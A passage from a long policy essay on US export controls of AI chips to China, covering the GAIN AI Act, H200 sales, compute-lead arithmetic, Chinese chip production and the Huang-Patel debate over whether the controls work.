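Congress was meanwhile considering Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which was based on the idea that chips were scarce and would have given American customers priority. According to ExecutiveGov, before a company could get a licence to sell advanced chips to China, it would have had to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal, with at least 15 business days of public notice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Senate NDAA Includes US First AI Chip Sales Provision* that every chip sold abroad is one America can't use.

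The Senate passed the bill in October as part of the annual defence bill, as MacKenzie reported in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. The House version did not include it, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December. New chip bills followed in 2026.

Libertarians who dislike permits in general also disliked this one. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) called it a price control in practice. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act Would Undermine US AI Preeminence* argued that foreign customers would pay less for American chips if they knew someone could take the deal from them at the last minute. Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?* objected that private petitioners, as well as officials, could block a sale. Private parties could then hold up sales that officials were ready to allow, which would bring chip licensing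 closer to vetocracy.

### Is it inconsistent to want this permit?

An export licence is a permit, and BIS has many of the faults that abundance writers find in permitting offices. IFP calls the bureau underfunded, understaffed and dependent on outdated technology, and proposes more money and better staff. That fits the half of the abundance agenda concerned with making government work well, but it doesn't explain why the permit should exist.

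Someone could, without contradiction, want faster permits for American data centres and tighter chip licences for Chinese ones, both to get more computing power running in America. This argument builds on IFP's point about production slots. Refusing a housing permit leaves a city with fewer homes, but when BIS refuses a chip licence while the factories are full, the same number of chips goes to different buyers. In IFP's inelastic scenarios, American buyers would get about 16% fewer chips if China bought 26% of Nvidia's output, and 28% fewer if it bought 45%.

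This reply holds only if the factories are full. There was good evidence of that early in 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive named manufacturing capacity as the constraint and the four largest cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure, up from $230 billion the year before. By the autumn the evidence was less clear. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes how a remark about supply had fed fears of a shortage before Nvidia qualified it by distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals. IFP also softened its wording, from saying in April that supply was short to saying in October that sales to China would hurt American buyers *if* demand exceeded capacity.

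Supply also looks less fixed over a longer period. IFP expected American chip production to rise by 88% between 2025 and 2026, and steady orders from China might give manufacturers a reason to expand further.

In a year when supply isn't short, refusing a licence means Nvidia makes fewer chips, just as refusing a housing permit means a builder builds fewer homes. American buyers gain nothing directly. But the elastic column of IFP's table still falls from 11.7 to 4.0, nearly as far as the inelastic one. Most of the damage IFP predicts therefore comes from China having more computing power rather than from scarcity, and anyone who wants the controls in such a year has to defend them on security grounds.

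The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers a right of first refusal on the chips. If none wanted them, the sale could have gone ahead, subject to the usual licence. Someone who cared only about scarcity should have preferred that to a ban, but IFP wanted the B30A kept out of China whether or not Americans wanted to buy it.

Security is a good reason to require a permit, and requiring one is consistent with the vetocracy critique, which is aimed at lawsuits and delay. But anyone who accepts chip licences for security reasons agrees that a product can be dangerous enough for the government to limit its supply. They can still oppose licences for frontier models, but they need a better reason than a general objection to permits.

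The cost to Nvidia of losing China also depends on supply, and is small when the company can sell every chip elsewhere. Mowshowitz made this point in October, when Nvidia was selling out and expected $500 billion in revenue through 2026. IFP's own figures imply that China would provide between 22% and 35% of Nvidia's revenue when supply can expand. Digital Liberty's *Why the GAIN Act Is a Net Loss for U.S. Technology* argues that a chipmaker can't put profits lost this way into research. This is a serious objection because designing a new chip costs about the same however many copies the company sells.

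So far it is hard to see the damage in Nvidia's products. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that the company's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Nobody knows what Nvidia would have designed with the extra money, but it sells everything it makes, so it probably has enough cash for research.

### Faster permits in exchange for security

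IFP's plan for Special Compute Zones combines easier building with new restrictions. Under it, the federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI data centres of at least five gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest clusters at the time. In return, the companies would have to protect their models well enough to keep out Chinese state hackers. The plan cites as a precedent the CHIPS Act, which required chipmakers that took its subsidies to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in China.

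IFP bases its case for more domestic rules on competition among American companies rather than with China. It argues that each company would like better security, but one that spends heavily on it falls behind the others. If the government offers all of them faster access to power in exchange for better security, none loses ground by accepting.

The plan offers much less to the neighbours of these sites, who would lose most of the means of objecting that environmental law now provides. It suggests that emergency defence powers might override state and local restrictions such as zoning, and that agencies could classify environmental reviews, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. Gas turbines would supply much of the power in the near term. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball later worked, also proposed the zones in *Developing an AI Action Plan*, along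 with an end to Biden's clean-energy requirement for AI data centres on federal land.

IFP's conditions would protect a model from theft. To check whether models are dangerous, its submission to the White House separately proposed giving the government's AI Safety Institute a national security mission. The institute would evaluate American and foreign models, including unreleased ones, and report to security officials. IFP didn't propose giving the institute the power to stop a release.

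The bargain's practical weakness is that it only binds companies that need the government's help. In July 2025 Trump signed an order on the permitting half of the bargain. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) promises qualifying projects expedited review and the use of federal land. The more of this help companies can get without security conditions, the less the government has left to offer in exchange for those conditions.

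## December 2025: how much of the American lead H200 sales would give away

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, a month after he refused to allow sales of the B30A. Buyers would need approval, and the US government would take 25% of the proceeds, up from 15% for the H20. The H200, released in 2024, was the best chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell.

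In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire wrote that the decision in effect ended the policy of maximising America's lead. Like IFP, he argued that buyers can make up for weaker chips by linking many of them together. He also warned that Chinese companies with chips to spare could build data centres abroad that compete with American ones. He thought Nvidia might export three million H200s in 2026, which would at least triple the computing power China could otherwise add that year.

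### The January rule

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials now review applications case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Chips for China must first travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing. The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, which is meant to get around the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes the conditions on supply. An exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that it won't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Exports of a chip to China also can't exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States. The institute estimates that this cap allows about 787,500 H200s, and at most about a million chips once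 AMD's are included.

These conditions keep the GAIN AI Act's idea that Americans should come first when chips are scarce, but BIS didn't say how officials should check this. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock would deprive American buyers. By March 2026 that stock was about 950,000 H200s, and worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Making new chips for China could deprive American buyers, because TSMC and the main memory makers had already sold all they could make. If officials applied the rule strictly in 2026, China could buy little beyond the old stock.

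### How much worse is an H200 than a Blackwell chip?

The day before Trump's announcement, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) estimated how much such sales would reduce the American lead in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* They describe the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The specifications in their appendix imply a ratio of 6.7, since the H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H20 does 296. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time. Huawei didn't plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

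The H200 is harder to compare with Blackwell. A B300, the best Blackwell chip, does 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it takes about two and a half H200s to match one. But the H200 is cheaper, and people building data centres care about the cost of a given amount of computing.

Khan and colleagues work this out with servers of eight chips each, using rental prices as a stand-in for purchase prices. A B300 server rents for $41.24 an hour and an H200 server for $22.58, but the B300 server has 2.25 times the processing power. Renting 2.25 H200 servers costs 23% more than renting one B300 server. The extra servers also need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and about 1.5 times as much electricity. In a typical training cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%, so the H200 cluster's relative cost is:

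0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 = 1.45

The paper calls this a premium of around 50%, compared with 20% for the B30A. Networking accounts for more than half of the H200 premium. A Chinese company could therefore build a training cluster as powerful as an American one if it or its government were willing to pay about 50% more.

For inference, Nvidia has advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200. Khan and colleagues divide this figure by 2 because it is based on a number format that few companies fully exploit, by 3.5 because it is based on poorly connected H200s, and by 2.5 because H200s cost less. That leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The second adjustment is the least certain because it depends on Chinese engineers being able to connect H200s in larger groups than Nvidia currently supports. Industry experts told the researchers that without these larger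 groups, running a typical large model at commercial speeds would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s.

### FP4 and FP8

That number format is FP4, which stores each number in 4 bits instead of the 8 used by FP8. FP stands for floating point, the computer's version of scientific notation. FP4 is less precise because 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, while 8 bits can represent up to 256, but it takes half the memory and lets a suitable chip calculate faster. A B300 does three times as many operations a second in FP4 as in FP8.

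Hopper chips can't calculate in FP4. They can store a model's numbers in FP4 and do the arithmetic in FP8, which eases the memory bottleneck in inference but doesn't help with training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

The size of the American lead depends partly on software. If American companies learn to train models in FP4, their Blackwell chips immediately become more useful, while China gains only on whatever Blackwells it has smuggled in. In December 2025, Khan and colleagues knew of no flagship model trained this way, and industry experts told them it was an open question whether anyone would manage it, so they calculated the lead both with and without FP4 training.

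### What China makes and what it would buy

The paper puts China's output of AI chips, measured by computing power, at 1–4% of American output in 2025, the same range as in the B30A paper, and at 1–2% in 2026. American output means chips designed by American companies, wherever they are made. Adamson and colleagues reached their 2026 figure of 167,000 B300-equivalents by averaging two outside forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, and adding 50% for other Chinese designers. That total is 2.4% of American output, slightly above the 1–2% range because the range covers only Huawei.

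China may itself make less than this. Adamson and colleagues point out that every Huawei AI chip outside analysts had taken apart contained a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea, stockpiled before the rules tightened. China may also make more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that SMIC and Huawei could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if they used all of SMIC's advanced capacity for them.

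But a processor also needs high-speed memory, and Adamson and colleagues expected China to make enough in 2026 for only about 275,000 of Huawei's chips. In his December analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire made far more generous assumptions, including two million Huawei chips in 2026, and still estimated Huawei's computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's. China's share is probably small on any reasonable estimate, though whether it is 1% or 4% makes a big difference to the ratio.

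The estimates of demand are much weaker. The Hopper paper reuses the B30A paper's scenarios, in which China buys chips worth 26% or 45% of Nvidia's planned output, or a large share of the whole American industry's. The 45% is modelled on 2024, when Chinese firms stockpiled so much foreign chipmaking equipment that several suppliers got well over 40% of their revenue from China. Khan and colleagues assume that Chinese buyers would spend the same on H200s as on B30As but get only 70% as much computing power, and that Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies. None of this is a forecast of what the Chinese government would allow its companies to buy.

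### The results

The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would get than China from chips made in 2026. Going by the scenarios the two papers share, in the mildest case only Nvidia sells to China, China's spending is at the 26% level, and factories can make extra chips. In the most extreme case, the whole American industry sells to China and the factories are already full.

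| | No exports or smuggling | Unlimited H200 sales, mildest case | Unlimited H200 sales, most extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies calculate in FP8 | 21 times | 4.0 times | 1.3 times |
| American companies make wide use of FP4 | 49 times | 6.7 times | 2.1 times |

According to the paper's summary, unrestricted sales would shrink the American lead from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. Each range mixes two number formats. The drop from 49 to 6.7 assumes wide use of FP4, while the drop from 21 to 1.2 (1.3 in the body of the paper) assumes FP8. One sentence in the body also gives the range 1.3–4.0 for FP4, which looks like a mistake, since FP4 favours the side with the Blackwells.

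A reader can roughly reproduce the 21 and the 49 from the 31 in the B30A paper. That paper measured chips by the export rules' score, which includes the B300's FP4 speed. Counting only FP8 cuts the B300's score by a third and lowers the 31 to 21. In the scenario where FP4 works well, Khan and colleagues treat 70% of American computing power as three times as fast, which multiplies the American total by 2.4 and raises the lead to about 49.

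Both starting figures leave out smuggling, as does the B30A paper's 31. Allowing for IFP's 4% leakage lowers the FP8 lead from 21 to about 10, and the mildest sales scenario would then cut it to 4.

### Why a small share of the chips matters so much

Suppose America makes U units of computing power in a year, China makes C, and E units of the American output go to China. Leaving other countries aside, the American lead is:

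ratio = (U − E) / (C + E)

If U = 21 and C = 1, the ratio with no exports is 21. If a tenth of American output goes to China, E is 2.1, so America keeps 18.9 units, China has 3.1, and the ratio falls to about 6.1. China starts with so few chips that any sizeable purchase multiplies its supply, which in this case more than triples while America's falls by 10%.

If the exported chips come from extra production, America keeps all 21 units and the ratio is U / (C + E).

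| Share of American output exported | Ratio if America gives up the chips | Ratio if factories make extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 21 |
| 1% | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| 5% | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Whether the chips are extra matters little unless China buys a large share. At a 50% share, it determines which country is ahead.

Selling H200s to China can reduce the American lead by more than this formula implies, because Nvidia would be using scarce parts to make an older product. An H200 needs six stacks of high-speed memory, and a B200, another Blackwell chip, needs eight of the same kind. The Institute for Progress calculates that if memory is the bottleneck, making 100,000 H200s delays about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. If a tenth of output goes to China, that lowers the ratio from 6.1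 to about 5.6.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what the January rule allows. A million H200s would have about 1.6 times the computing power of all the chips the December paper expected China to make in 2026. Nvidia could supply nearly all of them from stock, so America would lose little. The ratio would then be 21 / 2.6, or about 8. The Institute for Progress says in its March paper that a million chips would be about four times what China could make that year, which implies a much lower estimate of Chinese production than in its December paper.

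The ratio can exaggerate the change, though. When it falls from 21 to 6.1, the absolute gap falls only from 20 units to 15.8, about a fifth. The ratio is a good measure of how many more users America can serve or how many more experiments its researchers can run, but a poor guide to whether China can train one very good model, which takes a certain amount of computing power in one place however much America has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes a similar objection to national totals, arguing that the outcome depends on whether China can centralise enough of its compute. On that view, a few hundred thousand H200s could matter a great deal if one company got them, and much less if Beijing divided them among many.

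### One year's chips and the installed stock

These ratios cover only chips made in 2026, but both countries already had many others. CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a roughly threefold lead, or more given the better quality of American chips. Adamson and colleagues cite an estimate that America had about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China. The lead in new chips is far bigger than the lead in existing ones, partly because the controls began only in 2022 and did not cover the A800 and H800 until late 2023.

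A sale reduces America's lead by less if old chips are counted as well as new ones. Adamson and colleagues expected the world's stock of Nvidia chips to grow to 2.3 times its size during 2026, so the new chips would amount to about 1.3 times the old ones. If America makes 21 new units, it probably already had about 16, and a fivefold lead means China had about 3.2. With one new unit for China, America would end the year with 37 units and China with 4.2, a ratio of 8.8. Exporting a tenth of the new American chips would reduce this ratio to 5.5, a fall of a little over a third, compared with 70% when only new chips are counted. This calculation is rough because it applies a worldwide growth rate to America.

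Looking at one year's production is still reasonable when deciding on future sales. When the stock of chips more than doubles in a year, new chips soon make up most of it, and several years of exports would bring the overall lead down towards the lower ratios in the table.

On the other hand, the H200 is ageing. Khan and colleagues found that developers had used recent chip generations to train frontier models for about four years, which would keep Hoppers useful for this through 2026 and perhaps longer. In December 2025, Hoppers were still the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters. But Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, and Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, has since shipped, so an H200 that reached China in late 2026 was worth less than one that arrived in January.

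### What Nvidia sold in 2026

By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to the Institute for Progress, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia made about 250,000 more by early March, then stopped because the Chinese government had not yet approved the imports. It reportedly used the factory capacity to make Vera Rubin chips for American customers instead. In mid-March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that approvals had come through and production would restart.

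Very few H200s reached China before the summer. In late August, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country. *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reported that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although the US government had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company.

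Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. The government's 25% share of the sales would be $600 million. In November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips to China and left them out of its forecast.

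At the reported price of about $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys roughly 90,000 H200s. Sales in the previous quarter add at most 33,000. The total of about 120,000 is an eighth of what the January rule might have allowed and 4% of the three million that McGuire thought possible. Those chips equal about a fifth of China's own expected production in 2026, so in the worked example they would lower the American lead from 21 to between 17 and 18. The mildest unrestricted scenario in the Hopper paper lowers the lead to 4.

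The paper was wrong about demand because it paid too little attention to Beijing. It noted that China had placed no restrictions on the H200 and had no chip as good, and inferred that Chinese companies would buy it in large numbers. In the B30A paper, Adamson and colleagues had similarly expected Chinese bans on Nvidia's chips to be short-lived or limited if Beijing wanted to avoid falling further behind. Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, was more cautious, pointing to early reports that China might turn down the H200 as it had the H20.

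This doesn't refute the paper's main calculation, which was about unlimited sales, or show that approving the H200 was harmless. Sales in 2026 were subject to Chinese import controls and an American cap, which they never came close to reaching. The lead survived mostly because few chips arrived. If Beijing had let its companies buy everything the January rule allowed, the same arithmetic would give a lead of about 8.

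## January to April 2026: whether the controls work and what a lead is for

Partway through *America's chip export controls are working*, a January 2026 essay in his newsletter *Noahpinion*, Noah Smith asks why the United States should want to stay ahead of China in AI at all. His answer is deterrence, and he reaches it in steps:

1. China can easily out-manufacture the United States, so America can't count on winning a long war.
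2. Beijing holds back from attacking Taiwan or Japan mainly because it might lose, and the likeliest way to lose is a short war that American technology decides.
3. AI is the most versatile new technology, so an American lead in it gives China's leaders one more reason to wait.
4. American models are better mainly because Chinese companies are short of compute.
5. H200 sales would ease that shortage, and Chinese models would catch up.

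Smith concludes that selling H200s makes a third world war "a bit more likely in the next decade". He wants a lead that could delay a war by five or ten years, not permanent supremacy. By then, he thinks, China might have a less aggressive leader, its ageing population might have lost its appetite for war, or India might have grown strong enough to balance China.

The argument requires only that China's leaders suspect American AI could ruin an invasion. It doesn't depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything, so it can persuade readers who find superintelligence far-fetched. But nobody outside the Chinese leadership can check how much that suspicion affects its decisions.

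Smith admits it isn't clear how armed forces would use language models, but suggests coordinating drone swarms or hacking on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from April 2026, has since given some evidence of military use. It credits AI with improvements in targeting and logistics that made possible an unprecedented American air campaign over Iran. But it also argues that armies still need huge quantities of munitions, and that the advantage of having new software first fades as opponents adapt. If so, AI can't offset China's manufacturing advantage for long, and Smith's argument depends on it doing so.

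Smith also leaves out two ways the controls could make war more likely. If Chinese leaders expect to fall further behind each year, they have a reason to attack sooner. And since Chinese companies can't buy the best chips from Taiwan's factories, China would lose less if a war destroyed those factories. These effects may be small, but Smith says the effect he describes is small too.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with his claim a year earlier, after DeepSeek's release, that companies quickly copy one another's models and a technical lead doesn't last. It is stronger as an argument about chips, because a country with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many copies of a model, even after its rival has matched that model.

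### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales also say they want to preserve America's lead. They argue that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing for CUDA, the company's programming software, and that Huawei will lose the customers and income it needs to improve.

Smith thinks this plan can't work when American officials keep announcing it. China has been trying to build its own chip industry for over a decade, and he expected its companies to buy every Chinese chip they could get and American ones as well. He quotes the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, who predicted that Chinese firms would use Nvidia's chips while they could, keep investing in Huawei's, and drop Nvidia once Huawei's were good enough. Alperovitch added that Beijing would limit imports if Huawei needed the demand.

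Alperovitch was closest to what happened in 2026. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, Chinese customs officials said in January that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, and the government told companies to halt their orders. It later let a few firms import some. The first chips arrived in August, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Smith was right that Beijing wouldn't take the bait but wrong, at least for that year, that Chinese companies would add American chips to their own.

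Beijing's conduct also weakens Smith's argument that if the controls really helped China build a chip industry, its government would welcome them instead of complaining. In 2026 that government itself kept out most of Nvidia's chips, apparently because it thought this would help Chinese chipmakers. This supports the claim, made by those who favor selling to China, that Nvidia's absence benefits Huawei, but it doesn't give them a remedy, because Washington can't make Beijing buy the chips.

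Huawei has gained from Nvidia's absence. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon as set to dominate chip sales for AI servers in China. By the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company's Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

But The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand and raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%. When a company sells everything it makes, a competitor's sales don't reduce its volume, but they might hold down its prices and leave it less profit to invest in better chips. This is the most plausible version of the claim that exports weaken Huawei, but the effect would be modest because the Chinese state supports the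 company.

Smith and the sellers also disagree about how a separate Chinese technology would fare abroad. Smith thinks Chinese chips might come to suit only Chinese customers, as Galapagos animals evolved to suit only their islands. Nvidia fears that the popularity of Chinese open models will spread the use of Chinese hardware around the world. Huawei has looked at markets in Malaysia and Egypt, but it will struggle to export many chips while it can't meet demand in China. An Asia Society essay from the spring of 2026 points out that selling Nvidia's chips to China could free some of Huawei's for export, the opposite of what the sellers intend.

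### How many chips China can make

Huawei can design good chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, Chris McGuire recalled that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, which TSMC made. After the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company produced no new AI chips until 2024, when it made a substantially worse one in China.

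McGuire used the two companies' published plans to estimate how far behind Huawei would be in 2027. Nvidia's chip for the third quarter of that year was due to be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's chip of the same year. If Nvidia made about 7.5 million of them, the number Huawei would need to match it is:

7.5 million × 26 = 195 million chips

McGuire put this at 11 million silicon wafers a year, even on generous assumptions about how many chips come out faulty. TSMC produces about 17 million a year for all kinds of chips. Press reports at the time put Huawei's 2026 production at 600,000 Ascend chips.

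Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has since moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to the start of 2027. IFP had expected Huawei to have nothing as good as an H200 before the end of that year. The earlier launch doesn't make the chip more powerful, though, and at the event where it announced the change, Huawei admitted that its supply can't keep up with demand.

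Production is hard to expand partly because so many of the chips SMIC makes for Huawei are defective. In 2022 SMIC surprised Washington with a 7-nanometre chip, which Smith calls a "Potemkin breakthrough" because few of the chips worked and the promised move to 5 nanometres was repeatedly delayed. The Asia Society essay describes a 5-nanometre-class process at SMIC that costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many usable chips.

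To do much better, SMIC probably needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits. Only ASML sells these machines, and it doesn't sell them to China. In his January essay, Smith discusses a report that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It produced the right light but no working chips, and it lacked the precise optics that only Western suppliers make. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

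Evidence from the autumn of 2026 supports Smith's scepticism. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Commercial machines use several hundred watts, and the light source is only one part of a machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that some experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years.

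China has done better with the older deep ultraviolet machines, which SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own in July 2026. If these machines prove reliable, SMIC could make many more chips of the kind it already makes, even if America and its allies stopped selling it tools. That would erode the controls more quickly than an EUV machine that is years away.

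Executives at Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said publicly that they are short of compute. Companies that want import licences or subsidies have reason to complain, but their customers have noticed the shortage too. Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, limited new subscriptions to its coding product to 20% of the previous daily number because its servers were overwhelmed. In September 2026, developers like DeepSeek were still training their models largely on Nvidia's chips and then running them on Chinese ones. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

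### The debate between Huang and Patel

In *Jensen Huang*, a podcast episode from April 15, 2026, Patel put the case for controls to Nvidia's chief executive, saying he was playing devil's advocate. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced days earlier and considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

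Patel accepted that China could eventually train a model like this with perhaps a tenth of America's computing power. But he thought it mattered that an American company got there first, because Anthropic could hold the model back for about a month while American companies used it to find and repair their own security flaws. The number of copies also mattered, since a million copies of an AI hacker can do far more damage than a thousand.

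This gives a lead a more definite purpose than Smith does. Buchanan had hoped in 2025 that the chip controls would allow time for safety, and here Anthropic used some of that time. It did so by choice, however, and nothing requires the next company with such a model to wait.

Huang replied that China already had all the compute it needed. He said Mythos had taken only a "fairly mundane" amount to train, and that Chinese companies could link more of their old chips together because they had cheap energy and empty data centres. He also said 7-nanometre chips were "essentially Hopper", the generation used to train most current models. That isn't accurate, because TSMC makes the H200, a Hopper chip, with a more advanced process.

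His technical argument about design was better. He said Blackwell performs 50 times as well as Hopper, although its transistors improved by only about 75%. If most progress comes from design and software, China could keep improving its chips without EUV machines. The 50-fold figure is probably marketing, since Khan and colleagues reduced a similar claim of 30 times to about 1.7 times after accounting for cost and better-connected H200s. Even so, he is right that a country stuck on an old manufacturing process can still improve its chips.

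Most of Huang's case was commercial. He described AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and applications at the top, and said America should try to win every layer. He saw no reason for Nvidia to lose the world's second-largest market for the sake of another layer. He said that about half of AI developers are in China and that if their models run best on Chinese hardware, other countries will want that hardware too. Patel objected that selling iPhones and Teslas to China hadn't stopped strong Chinese rivals from emerging. Huang answered that people switch cars easily but find it very hard to leave a computing system they have built on.

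The evidence on how easily AI developers can switch chips is mixed. American developers run their models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and Chinese developers now move models from Nvidia to Huawei, so switching is possible. But Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia for training, which shows that switching isn't easy.

Patel then said Huang was contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because Nvidia's chips were much better and that China would achieve the same things without Nvidia. Huang denied this, saying that buyers with no better choice take what is available. That explains why they would buy from Huawei, but not why they would do as well with its chips. Huang later granted that Nvidia's sales would give China more compute and asked, "So what?"

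Two weeks later, Smith judged that Patel had won the debate. He thought Patel's argument "relies on a lot of assumptions" but was coherent, and that Huang's wasn't. If many old Chinese chips can do the job, Smith asked, why do AI companies pay so much for new ones that Nvidia earns up to $120 billion a year in profit, and why would China want to buy them? He also noted that Huang had praised Chinese researchers for inventing clever algorithms in response to a shortage of compute.

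Nvidia's profits show that its chips are the cheapest way to do a lot of computing. That proves less than Smith supposes, because a government might willingly pay more to use domestic chips. McGuire's figures are a better answer to Huang. Even assuming that Huawei can link its chips together with no loss, McGuire finds that there won't be enough of them.

That shortage supports Smith's point that the chip controls matter only because the equipment controls have worked. ChinaTalk argued that the debate over chip sales had distracted Washington from equipment controls, on which the administration had done almost nothing.

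The equipment controls have more critics than Smith acknowledges. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* warns that they will cripple American toolmakers, one of the few parts of the chip industry still doing advanced manufacturing in the United States. These companies bear much of the cost of a policy that benefits everyone else.

### If superintelligence isn't close

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that strict controls made sense only as part of a sprint to superintelligence. If it were only a few years off and needed the best chips, delaying China could give America a permanent advantage. But progress seemed to have "hit a wall", models were becoming interchangeable, and Zhipu had built a good one entirely on Chinese chips. On that view, the controls were costing American companies a huge market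 for little in return.

The claim about a wall was out of date within two months. Mythos, Patel's example, had a new ability with obvious military uses, and its developer had withheld it for that reason. The case for the controls also depends less on superintelligence than Brookings supposes. Smith's deterrence argument doesn't mention it, and McGuire says some of the officials who designed the 2022 rules, himself included, were unsure AI would keep improving with more compute but thought the policy would be worthwhile either way.

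Sebastian Mallaby, who had supported the controls in 2022, raised a stronger doubt. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast with McGuire, he put China three to six months behind and said this gap was too short to matter. He argued that how fast a country builds AI into its factories and armed forces could easily make a bigger difference. McGuire replied that no country could overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months through faster adoption, and that the controls would have more effect as models needed more compute. He added that if China really is faster at adopting AI, it would be ahead overall as soon as its models matched American ones.

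Mallaby is right that a three-month lead wouldn't deter anyone for long. But it could be enough time for repairs, since Patel described Anthropic using a month for them.

### Selling China a limited number of chips

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, assumed that the administration would sell chips and asked how to limit the damage. They proposed selling only chips that match the best China can make in quantity, so that Chinese buyers wouldn't automatically benefit whenever Nvidia's chips improved. They estimated that America had 9 to 12 times as much total AI computing power as China, and suggested capping sales to keep that ratio from falling below 8 or 9. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wanted to stop sales whenever it fell below 10.

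Suppose America has 10 units and China has 1. If factories make extra chips for China, the ratio falls to 8 when China has 1.25 units, so sales could add a quarter to China's stock. But if American officials had overlooked a fifth of China's chips, the true ratio would already be 8, and the allowance would be used up before Nvidia sold anything. An error of that size is quite possible. As Phillips-Robins and Tan note, the government thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000.

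The limit on quality would give American sellers a strong incentive to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are, a problem McGuire described months earlier. Beijing also seems unlikely to admit chips no better than Huawei's after turning away most of the H200s, which were better. Still, the limit is the most practical of the compromises, because it keeps a lead of a chosen size without requiring anyone to prove that a larger one is worth the lost sales.

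### What the United States might trade its lead for

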